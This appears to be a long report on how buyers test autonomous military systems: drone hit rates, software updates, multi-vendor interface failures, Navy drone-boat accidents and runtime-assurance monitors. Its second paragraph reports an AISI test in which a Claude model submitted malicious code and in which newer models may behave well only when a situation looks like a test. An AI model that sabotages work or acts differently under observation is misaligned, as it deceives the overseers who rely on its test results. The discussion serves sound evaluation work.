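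The Volkswagen cars had passed their official emissions tests. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University fitted measuring equipment to cars, drove them on ordinary roads and found that they emitted more than they had in the tests. The researchers did not need access to the source code. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update that December. Californian regulators tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted far too much. A buyer who accepted the update because of the company's explanation would have been wrong about both the cause of the excess emissions and whether the update had fixed them.

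During a test in July 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that ran the test, reported that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often said they were being tested. The newer models may behave better in general, or only when a situation looks like a test. If the second explanation is right, the lower attack rate is weaker evidence of how they will act in real use.

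A collision-avoidance program can behave differently in a test without having any concept of a test. If an escort boat followed the patrol boat through every trial used to train the planning software, the software might have learned to turn early whenever a vessel is close astern. It would then pass the skiff at a safe distance in the navy's trial, which also uses an escort, but pass much closer on patrol without one. The vendor's engineers could be unaware of this.

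The navy can check for it in the same way as the researchers in West Virginia. It can leave a skiff with a hidden satellite receiver on a routine patrol route and compare the passing distances with those from announced trials. If the typical distance is 300 metres in trials and 120 metres on patrol, the software is responding to something that differs between the two. The navy couldn't then rely on the trial results, even though it wouldn't yet know the cause.

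### Trials of two German attack drones

Military buyers rarely publish trial results, but journalists have obtained figures for two German loitering munitions, small drones that circle over an area and dive into a target. The HX-2, made by the start-up Helsing, and the Virtus, made by its rival Stark, both use AI to recognise targets. In April 2025 the German armed forces announced two contracts for loitering munitions, and Janes reported that their leaders would decide on larger purchases after comprehensive tests.

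Stark's Virtus drone did badly in early trials. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark* reports that Stark took four drones to a British Army exercise in Kenya in October 2025 and launched two, and both missed. The Jerusalem Post, drawing on the Financial Times and Handelsblatt, reports that Virtus had also failed twice in a German trial a few days earlier, when one drone veered off course and its battery caught fire. Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials* reports Stark's reply that its philosophy relies on "disciplined experimentation and rapid iteration".

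By December 2025, General Carsten Breuer, the head of the German armed forces, had put the hit probability of both drones in recent tests above 90 percent, as Kohanets and Frolova report in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*. With a 90 percent hit probability in the autumn, Virtus would have had a 1-in-10,000 chance of missing four times in a row. Stark may have improved the drone in the meantime, or the later tests may have been easier. Knowing which would require the number of flights, the conditions and the software version for each test.

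For the HX-2, two sets of flights have published counts:

| Flights | Launches or uses counted | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian front line, reported in early 2026 | 14 | 5 | 36% |
| US Army trial in Lithuania, 2026 | 17 | 15 | 88% |

The Lithuanian figures come from Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania*, which adds that the other two flights were near misses and that the drone tracked targets under jamming. Militarnyi reports the Ukrainian figures, which come from a document that Ukraine submitted to the German defence ministry and that the newspaper WELT obtained. Both rates are rough because there were so few flights. But if the drone's true hit rate were the same in both places, a gap this large in favour of the Lithuanian trial would occur by chance only about 0.3 percent of the time.

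The reports disagree about why the drones failed in Ukraine. According to WELT, most of the failures had technical causes, including unstable video and a rigid touch control. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* blames Russian jamming. If jamming was responsible, the jamming in the Lithuanian trial was too weak or of the wrong kind. If the touch control was responsible, the trial may have had better-trained operators, or Helsing may have fixed the control by then. Flight logs would probably be enough to determine the cause.

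Bloomberg separately reported that only a quarter of the HX-2 drones in one Ukrainian unit's tests had launched successfully. Helsing rejected many of Bloomberg's findings and expected good test performance to carry over to the battlefield, "including under electronic warfare conditions", according to Kyiv Post. The German defence ministry said its management hadn't reviewed or approved the presentation behind the report. Helsing later told DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) that too few HX-2s had flown at the front to allow a fundamental assessment. The small number of flights is a fair objection to the 36 percent figure, but it is equally an objection to relying on the 17 flights in Lithuania.

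Both drones have since passed German trials with live warheads, Virtus in late August 2026 and the HX-2 in November, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). Germany still hasn't placed series orders for them. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) reports that the German parliament allows series orders only once a drone has passed its whole qualification, of which the live-warhead trials against hard targets are one part.

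### Which changes make a new system

When the patrol boat's vendor sends a new version of the software, the navy can't repeat every test, so it has to work out which earlier results the change could have affected.

| Change | Earlier results that should still hold | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New wording on the operator's screen | How the boat sees and steers, if that code is separate | A crew using the new screen |
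| Larger minimum passing distance | How well the boat detects vessels | Every avoidance run, especially in narrow channels |
| Retrained perception model | How the hull turns and stops | Detection in all conditions, then avoidance |
| Same software on a heavier hull | Detection, if the cameras haven't moved | Turning, stopping and avoidance |
| Same boat in new waters | Steering and equipment checks | Detection and avoidance among local vessels |

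Retraining gives the most reason to doubt earlier test results. Correcting one rule in a program usually leaves the others unchanged, but ordinary retraining can change every number in the model. According to the Pentagon's manual, training can produce different models from the same data. If the vendor adds 2,000 pictures of anchored skiffs and retrains, the boat may get better at recognising skiffs and worse at recognising kayaks, even though the pictures of kayaks are the same. For testing purposes, a retrained perception model is a new one. Even compressing a trained model to fit a smaller computer can affect its behaviour, and the manual requires testers to consider this.

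Developers can limit the damage from a software change through code isolation, which means building safety-critical software separately from the rest so that a fault in one part can't spread to another. Without this separation, if the operator's screen and the steering software share a processor, a slow new animation on the screen could delay a turn. The guidebook on autonomous systems recommends code isolation because testers can then check non-critical changes quickly and save their effort for the critical ones. A navy without the source code has to trust the vendor that the software is isolated.

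Some systems change without an update. The guidebook describes a ground vehicle that keeps learning in use. After getting stuck on fallen branches, it starts avoiding brown surfaces, including usable brown roads. Such a vehicle can also lose its training for rare situations because it seldom meets them. Its test results therefore show only how it behaved at the time of the test. A buyer who can't see inside the software should at least insist on being able to switch this learning off.

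Users also change what a system is used for. The US Air Force's GBU-12 laser-guided bomb was designed for fixed targets such as buildings, and crews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. If a commander sends the patrol boat to guard a crowded anchorage, its record on open water is much less relevant there, even though the software is identical.

### Regression tests when the change is hidden

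The Department of Defense manual *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024) describes regression testing as a search for defects in the unchanged parts of modified software. This is much easier when the testers know which parts are unchanged. If the vendor's note reads "improved detection of small craft", the navy doesn't know whether the vendor adjusted one setting or replaced the whole perception model, so it can't choose tests to suit the change.

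Testers can still compare the two versions without access to the internals if the vendor provides a way to feed in recordings. They can run 5,000 recorded encounters through both versions overnight, then examine every case where the outputs differ. This is a form of what the Pentagon calls differential testing. If the update introduces an error in one recorded encounter in 1,000, a random sample of 5,000 will almost certainly include at least one example. But the comparison will miss errors that occur only in encounters with kayaks if the recordings contain no kayaks.

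A recording also can't respond to the boat's movements. If the new version turns ten degrees further than the old one did, the recorded pictures no longer show what its cameras would see. Recordings therefore work well for checking detection, but checking a whole manoeuvre requires a simulator or sea runs. If the navy uses the same 30 sea runs after every update, the vendor will learn them, so it helps to keep 20 fixed for comparison and draw ten new ones each time.

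American testers are formally entitled to more help than this. The software manual requires programme managers to ensure that operational testers have access to contractors' test data, automated test scripts and software pipelines (the tools that build and check each new version). Contractors' software factories must share their test results almost immediately. The navy could then see that the vendor's own regression tests had failed on kayaks, but only if the contract obliges the vendor to take part.

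### Fortnightly updates

If a navy has 30 patrol boats that each sail one mission a day, and the vendor sends a new version every second Monday, each version completes at most 420 missions before it is replaced. Even if all 420 succeed, the navy can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is no more than about one in 140, well short of its target of one in 1,000. A full year of 10,920 missions without a failure would support a limit of about one in 3,600 if they all used the same version. How many of those missions the navy can reasonably combine depends on how much the vendor changed in each version.

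The navy's first protection is version locking, a contract term that stops the vendor from changing the software on the boats until the navy agrees. The navy can confirm that a boat is running the approved version by computing a checksum, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. Locking also keeps known faults in place. If the vendor already has a repair for the anchored-skiff problem, the boats may still hit skiffs until the navy has tested and approved it.

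A useful change notice would state which components changed, whether the vendor retrained any model and on what new data, and which of the vendor's own tests got worse. The Pentagon has begun to ask for part of this. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a new instruction requires software projects to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code, and that a human must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. These records matter more as AI makes it easier to rewrite large parts of a program, because a one-line note may then describe thousands of changed lines.

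Once it has a notice, the navy might handle each update like this. On Monday night it compares the new version with the old one on recorded encounters. From Wednesday to Friday one boat makes its 30 runs at sea. On Saturday three of the 30 boats switch to the new version for five days. If nothing goes wrong, the rest follow on the second Friday, so the fleet is always 11 days behind the vendor.

This staged release gives the navy only 15 missions of evidence. They have a 79 percent chance of revealing a fault that spoils one mission in ten, but only a 14 percent chance of revealing one that spoils one in 100. The greater benefit is that a version that stops when it receives a certain satellite signal will strand three boats instead of 30. The crews also need a quick way to return to the old version, called rollback. The software manual requires testers to confirm that rollback works in realistic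 conditions. This is sensible because a boat may have to do it at sea over a poor radio link.

If one update in 50 contains a serious new fault and the navy's checks catch four out of five of those faults, the chance that at least one reaches the whole fleet in a year is about 10 percent with 26 updates. With four updates and the same assumptions, it is under 2 percent. This comparison overstates the advantage of updating less often, because a quarterly update contains more changes and is more likely to break something. A fault is also harder to trace to one change among sixty than to one among ten.

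After release, the navy has to watch for drift, a gradual change in the conditions or in the system's performance. Local fishermen might switch to low plastic boats, or winter might bring longer swells. The Pentagon's manual on AI requires testers to enable timely detection of data drift and support ways of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode. The navy can spot some signs of drift without access to the software's internals. If operators normally take over on two missions in 100, the fleet should see about 18 takeovers a month, and 45 would be a clear warning. The count won't include a skiff that neither the boat nor the operator noticed, so the navy would still need to send out its own skiff from time to time as a test.

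### Updating during a war

When an enemy adapts, leaving a weapon's software unchanged can be riskier than updating it. Helsing told DW that it was adapting the HX-2 to constantly changing electronic warfare measures. If changes in jamming reduced an unchanged drone's hit rate by a tenth every two weeks, a drone that started at 60 percent would be down to about 15 percent after six months. A fortnightly update that restored the hit rate would be worthwhile even if one in ten updates failed completely and left the unit unable to fly its drones for two weeks.

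A senior sergeant near Pokrovsk told DW that Helsing's older drone, the HF-1, did poorly at first, but that the manufacturer responded to the soldiers' feedback and the drone has since hit more than half of its targets in the area. The soldiers have a support chat with the company. An acceptance test in Germany could not have supplied the same information, because the relevant jamming was in Ukraine.

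But experienced users don't welcome every update. Ukrainian soldiers told Resilience Media that they sometimes have to choose between equipment they know works about 80 percent of the time and something new that might work better. If the new equipment turns out worse, people can die. A unit in that position has good reason to try an update on a few drones first, which takes an afternoon, while keeping the rest on the old version.

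Different parts of the patrol boat's software need updating at different rates. Its defences against jamming may need an update every fortnight in wartime, but fishing skiffs change little from year to year, so the collision-avoidance software could change twice a year after thorough tests. This works only if the two parts are separate. If an anti-jamming update changes how the boat estimates its own position, the collision-avoidance software will receive different positions, and the navy will have to repeat the tests with the skiff at sea.

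## Systems assembled from several companies' software

The patrol boat's anti-jamming and collision-avoidance programs may come from two companies. If so, the boat can fail even if each program passes all of its maker's tests.

People used to prevent most of these problems. A witness told the House Armed Services Committee in 2023 that until the 21st century the Pentagon made its equipment work together mainly by aligning doctrine and procedures, because humans operated nearly all of it. A helmsman who hears half an order over a bad radio asks for it again, but a program's response depends on how it was written, and its programmer may not have considered incomplete orders.

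### How working parts fail together

Suppose the patrol boat runs on three programs from three companies. The vendor's autonomy software chooses a course and speed. The hull builder's controller turns those into rudder and throttle movements. A third company's console lets an operator ashore take over by radio. The programs exchange messages across interfaces, which define each message's format and meaning.

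Companies may agree on a message's format but not on its meaning. For example, the autonomy software sends "speed 0" when a boat should hold its position, but the hull controller responds by putting the engine in neutral. The boat holds its position in the software vendor's simulator, and the propeller stops on the boatbuilder's test bench, so both companies record a pass. In a two-knot tide, however, the real boat drifts about 60 metres a minute.

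Delays add up in a similar way. Suppose the specification allows each part 0.5 seconds. The autonomy software takes 0.5 seconds to turn a camera picture into an order, the network takes 0.2 and the hull controller takes 0.5. Every part is within its limit, but the total delay is 1.2 seconds, and at 25 knots the boat travels 15 metres before the rudder moves. It may also turn too far, because the software is still working from pictures taken before the turn began.

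Losing a message matters more for some orders than for others. If the network loses one message in 1,000 and the autonomy software sends ten course orders a second, an order goes missing about every 100 seconds. Nobody notices, because the next one arrives a tenth of a second later. But the console may send "operator in control" only once, and if that message is lost, no later message will replace it.

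The companies also have to agree on whose commands take priority. If the hull controller follows the latest order, an operator's order to stop the boat lasts only a tenth of a second, until the autonomy software sends its next order. A better rule is to lock out the autonomy software while the operator has control, which works as long as every program is built to recognize the lock.

In one sequence, a boat is heading due east at 12 knots when the operator sees something on the camera and takes over.

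| Time | From | To | Message | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Console | Hull controller | Operator in control | The hull controller locks out the autonomy software and holds the last course |
| 0.1 s | Hull controller | Autonomy software | Operator in control | The network loses the message |
| 3 s | Autonomy software | Hull controller | Turn right to 120 degrees | The hull controller discards the order |
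| 3.1 s | Autonomy software | Console | Turning to avoid vessel | The operator reads this and leaves the boat to it |
| 27 s | | | | The boat hits a skiff that was 150 metres ahead when the software ordered the turn |

All three programs met their specifications. The hull controller was supposed to discard orders from the autonomy software while the operator had control, and the autonomy software was supposed to report its manoeuvres. The collision would probably not have happened if the hull controller had notified the autonomy software that it had discarded the order, or if the autonomy software had raised an alarm when the boat failed to turn. But somebody has to write a requirement for such a message into a contract, and each company could reasonably regard that as another company's job.

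Testers can find this fault without seeing inside any of the programs. They connect all three on a bench and insert a small program that loses, delays or repeats messages. If the boat uses 40 kinds of message, testing each disruption on each kind takes 120 tests, which a computer could run overnight. Testing every pair of those disruptions takes 7,140. The testers need a document that lists and explains the messages, and each company may consider its part confidential.

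### The drone-boat accidents of summer 2025

The US Navy had two accidents with drone boats off California within a few weeks of each other. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the drone accelerated and capsized it. Rescuers recovered the support boat's captain from the water without serious injury. According to the Navy's account in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a preliminary investigation indicated that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the drone's engine. The Navy wouldn't tell DefenseScoop whether a person or a technical malfunction had produced the command, or confirm the type of boat.

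In July, during a test meant to showcase the Pentagon's best autonomous boats, one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat struck its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, reported on 20 August that the boats came from two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the stalled boat by its appearance as a Saronic Corsair and the one that hit it as BlackSea's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC).

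The video shows that the boats collided and roughly how, but it can't show why the moving boat kept going. Its software may have failed to detect the stalled boat, or detected it and sent a command that never arrived. A person may also have been steering, since the GARC can be run by remote control.

A person whom Reuters describes as having direct knowledge attributed both accidents to a mixture of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from one unnamed source rather than an investigation report.

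Two other people told Reuters that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, had indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris. L3Harris was one of the companies whose autonomy software controlled some of the boats. The pause followed the July collision, but Reuters doesn't report that the collision caused it or that either boat involved was running L3Harris software. L3Harris declined to discuss the contract, but Toby Magsig, who oversees its autonomy products, said the company "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its command-and-control software.

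A fuller account of the June accident appeared the following year in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The Navy was testing GARCs with autonomy software from L3Harris and from Anduril. Crews were supposed to tow the boats well out to sea, with engines in neutral and autonomy off, before anyone enabled the software. According to Manson, a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent one L3Harris-equipped boat a message that disabled the lock on its autonomy mode. L3Harris said the operator wasn't its employee.

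Once in autonomy mode, the boat had to keep 80 metres away from all other objects, but it was tied to the towboat. It sped off, alternately accelerating and slowing, and crossed back and forth in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized. It then turned back towards the captain in the water, and another towboat had to move between them, all in three minutes.

A keep-away rule is sensible for a boat that is free to move, and its programmers may have tested it thoroughly on such boats, but a boat under tow cannot obey it. The towboat's captain could see what was going wrong but had no way to take control of the drone. The operator's mistaken message started the accident, but it could do this much harm only because of how the lock, the rule and the tow interacted. Manson's account leaves open how the autonomy mode came on once the lock was off, and why the boat turned back.

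The repairs fit that diagnosis. BlackSea's boats got a physical button that blocks accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. Rival companies were also to start sharing safety lessons. The button would not help with the sequence in the table, where the operator took control deliberately, but a clear display of who has control might.

According to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Law in Action, a launch of 30 boats running Anduril's Lattice software failed in May 2025, and four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force" unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and checked. Configuration usually means the settings that fit a program to a particular boat and network, so the warning suggests, but doesn't prove, a fault in how the parts fitted together.

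The Navy does not appear to have published any finding on the July collision, whereas investigators do publish findings on civil accidents. In August 2024 a pleasure boat on Lake Erie ran over a 16-foot drone boat that was collecting water samples for a US government agency. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated and, more than two years later, in October 2026, issued six recommendations on making such craft easier to see and safer to operate (Swanson, 2026, *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*). Any maker of drone boats can now read the report.

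Both types of boat from the July collision have stayed in use. The GARC took part in its first live-fire exercise in July 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). The same month, US forces used three Corsairs to strike a submarine and ship maintenance facility in Iran (Barrett, 2026, *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*). The Navy evidently considers the boats useful, but a boat used to strike a port doesn't have to be good at avoiding other boats, so the strike is little evidence of whether anyone has fixed the cause of the collision.

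### The Air Force's common interface

When each pair of companies invents its own interface, the buyer has to find the misunderstandings in each pair separately. The usual remedy is an open architecture, whose published interfaces let a buyer replace one company's component with another's. Britain's Ministry of Defence has one for military aircraft, called PYRAMID. The ministry's *PYRAMID Exploiter’s Pack Annex D Glossary Issue 4.1* (2023) describes it as a change in how the ministry designs and buys avionics, with systematic reuse of software.

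The US Air Force's interface standard for autonomy software is the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA. The government owns it, so no company can withhold the interface or charge for it. The Air Force uses it in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters.

A-GRA divides the software between two suppliers. According to U.S. Air Force briefing slides, the company that builds the aircraft provides "flight autonomy", the primary flight functions, and a separate provider supplies "mission autonomy", which handles tactics and the mission as a whole. On the patrol boat, the division would fall between the hull controller and the vendor's autonomy software. A-GRA standardises the interface between the two. This lets the Air Force buy mission software separately from the aircraft, as Colonel John Dayton explained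 in August 2025 (Taylor (2025), in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*).

A common interface could save a lot of engineering work. If an air force has five types of aircraft and six mission programs, and every pair needs its own adapter, engineers have to write 30 adapters. With a common interface they write 11, one for each aircraft and one for each program. But any of the 30 combinations could still go wrong. A standard can specify that speed is in metres per second and still allow two interpretations of "speed 0", and a new version of one mission program affects all five aircraft.

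### Two aircraft and three mission programs

In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it had used A-GRA to put software from Collins Aerospace, part of the defence company RTX, on General Atomics' YFQ-42A and software from Shield AI on Anduril's YFQ-44A. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* quotes Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs fighter purchasing, as saying that this "proves that we are not locked into a single solution or a single vendor".

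Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* reported that Anduril's aircraft had not yet flown with Shield AI's software, although the announcement gave the impression that both pairings of aircraft and software were already flying. The Collins software had run on the YFQ-42A in flight for more than four hours, while a human operator sent mission commands from the ground and the aircraft carried them out, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026). That is a fair test of whether messages get across the interface, but a weaker test of how the software makes its own decisions.

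The other pair flew within two weeks. The YFQ-44A took off and flew to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over and carried out a series of test tasks. The aircraft then switched in flight to Anduril's Lattice, which completed the same tasks. In a statement carried by ASDNews, *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026), Anduril credits A-GRA for the speed of the work. It also calls the integration "a significant technical endeavor" and says engineers from the two companies worked "shoulder-to-shoulder" for several months, through countless simulations and tests with the real hardware.

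Anduril may be right that months is quick for this kind of work, but the two companies needed months of each other's time even though both had adopted the standard. Hivemind also had prior experience with A-GRA. A flight on another General Atomics drone, the MQ-20, had checked its interfaces a year earlier, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026). A buyer therefore can't expect to integrate a rival's software in an afternoon.

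On 6 April a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics attributed the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity (*YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026). The company's president told Aviation Week that the autopilot was newly designed for the prototype (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). The company changed the software, and flights resumed in May. Helfrich said the response supported the programme's policy of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations (Breaking Defense). He has a point, since the purpose of a prototype is to find such faults before the aircraft enters service.

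Testing has since moved to more complicated combinations. By September the YFQ-42A was flying with crewed fighters (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*). In October the pilot of an F-22 fighter controlled Anduril's aircraft from the cockpit for the first time (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*). On 1 December, Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that the YFQ-42A had fired a missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target.

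Each step adds an interface. An aircraft that takes orders from a fighter pilot, a ground station and its own mission software has the same problem as the patrol boat: it must be clear who is in command, and the aircraft is flying at several hundred knots. These flights show that the connections can work, but measuring how often they fail would take many more flights and some deliberately lost messages. The standard is also still growing. The Air Force has brought in Merlin Labs to extend A-GRA to detecting faults and recovering from them, according to Flying's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy*.

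### What interface records reveal

The Air Force presents A-GRA as a way to avoid dependence on one vendor. Owning the interface helps a great deal with that, and it also strengthens the buyer's position in negotiations. It is less clear that owning the interface removes the buyer's need for the components' internals, even if the buyer can watch everything that goes in and out and replace any component that misbehaves.

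The argument is partly right. An interface record lists each message with its time, sender and receiver, and the buyer can often make one without asking the vendor for code. After the collision in the table, the hull controller's record would show that it sent "operator in control" at 0.1 seconds, and the autonomy software's record would show that it received nothing. An investigator could trace the accident to the network within the hour, which would spare the three companies months of blaming each other.

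Tracing a fault to the right company requires records from both the autonomy software and the hull controller, with clocks that agree. Suppose the autonomy software orders a turn three seconds after an operator takes over, and the hull controller correctly ignores the order. If the autonomy software's clock were four seconds slow, its record would put the order one second before the takeover. The hull controller would then seem to have ignored a valid order, and the navy would complain to the wrong company.

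Records from the July collision, if they exist, might likewise show whether the moving boat's autonomy software ever ordered a turn. If it did, investigators would look at the connection and the hull. If it didn't, the fault probably lay in the autonomy software or its sensor data, and the records would not narrow the cause further.

The patrol boat's testers would face the same limit on a night when every message arrived on time. The record shows that the autonomy software keeps ordering 12 knots due east, ten times a second, as the boat passes 15 metres from an anchored skiff. The software may have failed to detect the skiff, it may have mistaken it for a buoy, or its rules may treat 15 metres as a safe distance. Each case needs a different repair, but the recorded orders are identical in all three.

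General Atomics' crash is a real example of the difference. The autopilot belongs to the aircraft maker's half of A-GRA. A record of messages between the halves might have quickly ruled out the mission software as the cause, but it would hardly have revealed a miscalculated centre of gravity. Finding that error took a joint investigation by the company and the Air Force, as Defense One (2026) reports, with the autopilot's designers on hand. If General Atomics had refused to examine the autopilot, the Air Force would have known which half had failed but not what to change.

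Replacing a faulty component is possible only if a better one exists, and a common interface is very useful for finding out whether one does. Flying Hivemind and Lattice through the same tasks on one aircraft in one flight removes most of the differences, such as airframe and weather, that usually make such comparisons unreliable. The February flight didn't establish which was better, since both completed their tasks. Anduril also had an advantage because it built both the aircraft and Lattice.

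A navy could compare two vendors' software fairly by sending the patrol boat past the skiff on 40 different approaches, making each approach once with each vendor's software and alternating which goes first. Suppose vendor A's software keeps a safe distance 38 times and vendor B's 33 times. Both succeed on 31 approaches, A alone succeeds on seven, and B alone succeeds on two, so the results differ on only nine. If the two products were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 18 percent of the time, so the navy would want to test more approaches before choosing A.

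Even a clear win would show only that A is better than B on this task, not that A is safe enough. Both might miss the same unlit skiffs, because rival programs tend to fail on the same hard cases. The nine approaches on which they differ are still useful, because testers can use them to identify which scenes to ask the vendors about.

A navy can also learn more by choosing where the interfaces go. If the contract requires the perception software to report every object it detects to the planning software in a standard message, the navy's testers can see from its own records which vessels the boat detected, without the vendor's internal logs. The drawbacks are that the vendor must give up some secrecy and that the added interface can fail.

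## Limiting software that has not been verified

Testers who can't establish that the patrol boat's autonomy software is safe can still keep some of its mistakes from reaching the rudder and throttle. They put a small program between the software and the hull controller to override any command that would take the boat outside safe limits, a method engineers call runtime assurance. Nobody can check the autonomy software thoroughly against a precise specification, but the small program has to be simple enough for the navy to verify in this way.

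### The monitor and the fallback

The vendor's autonomy software is the unverified controller, and it proposes each order. A monitor checks whether the order would endanger the patrol boat. A switching rule then passes the order on if it is safe or hands control to a verified fallback if it is not. The fallback could be a short program that holds the rudder steady and puts the engine in reverse.

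This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed it in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new control software without endangering the equipment it ran. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) argues that such methods matter more as controllers begin to use unverified techniques such as machine learning.

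The monitor has to switch early enough that the fallback can still keep the vehicle safe from every state in which the switch might happen. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't yet broken a rule against hitting walls, but no brakes can prevent the crash. The paper therefore distinguishes the states that a rule allows from the smaller set of safe states, from which the vehicle can obey the rule forever.

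A monitor can meet this condition by checking each order one step ahead. Ten times a second, it calculates where the boat would be a tenth of a second later if it followed the latest order. If the fallback could still stop the boat safely from there, the monitor passes the order on. Otherwise it discards the order and starts the fallback, which will work from the boat's present position because the monitor checked that position one step earlier.

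If the boat starts in a safe state and the monitor's calculations are right, this reasoning holds whatever the autonomy software does. The monitor would still stop the boat in time even if the vendor replaced the whole program or the program issued random orders.

### How far ahead the patrol boat must stop

Suppose the boat travels at 15 metres per second (about 29 knots), brakes at 1.5 m/s², and takes one second to start braking. It covers 15 metres during the delay and another 15²/(2 × 1.5) = 75 metres while braking, so it needs 90 metres to stop. If the radar can be wrong by 20 metres, the monitor has to switch when the radar shows an obstacle at 110 metres.

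An obstacle approaching head-on at 10 metres per second doubles the switching distance to 220 metres. The boat takes 11 seconds to stop, including the delay, and the obstacle covers 110 metres in that time.

| Boat's speed | Switching distance, stationary obstacle | Switching distance, obstacle closing at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 33 m | 77 m |
| 10 m/s | 63 m | 140 m |
| 15 m/s | 110 m | 220 m |

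If the monitor can't determine whether an object is moving, it has to use the last column, which is the worst case. In a winding creek with only 80 metres of visibility ahead, that would limit the boat to about 5 metres per second.

The figures also depend on the hull. A heavier load might reduce braking to 1.2 m/s² and lengthen the stopping distance from 90 metres to about 109. If nobody updates the monitor, the extra distance uses up nearly all of the 20 metres allowed for radar error. The navy therefore needs to verify the monitor again whenever somebody changes the boat, though not when the vendor changes the autonomy software.

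### The cost of needless stops

A monitor with wide safety margins will often stop the boat when there is no danger. Suppose the autonomy software would cause a collision once in 1,000 missions, and the monitor raises one false alarm per mission. The crew ashore will see about 1,000 needless stops for every useful one, and someone will soon want to turn the monitor off.

The US Air Force faced this problem with a system that keeps F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. The system predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn, less than 3,000 feet above the Arizona desert. According to Hobbs and colleagues, its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, behind doing no harm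 and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

To find out when a recovery would feel justified, researchers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up at the last moment they found comfortable. From this they decided that a recovery doesn't count as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. A navy could do something similar by asking experienced helmsmen to steer at a moored barge and recording when they turn away.

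A better fallback also reduces needless stops. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that Simplex gives the unverified controller only as much freedom as engineers can certify for the fallback. Their own design, for mobile robots, selects from several fallbacks while the robot is running. If the patrol boat could dodge a stationary obstacle in 60 metres of open water, its monitor could wait until the radar showed 80 metres instead of 110. The navy would then have to verify the turn as well as the stop, and the program that chooses between them.

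### Machine-learned pilots on the X-62A

The best-documented military example of runtime assurance is the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School modified to test control software. In December 2022, machine-learned programs, called agents, began flying it. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wanted to see whether agents trained in simulators could fly a real fighter.

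The aircraft's "safety trips", a system dating from the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. The school upgraded the aircraft's computers for the AI flights but did not change the trips. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current, an aviation news site, that this let the school give the aircraft to "completely unproven robots" and still class every flight as low risk.

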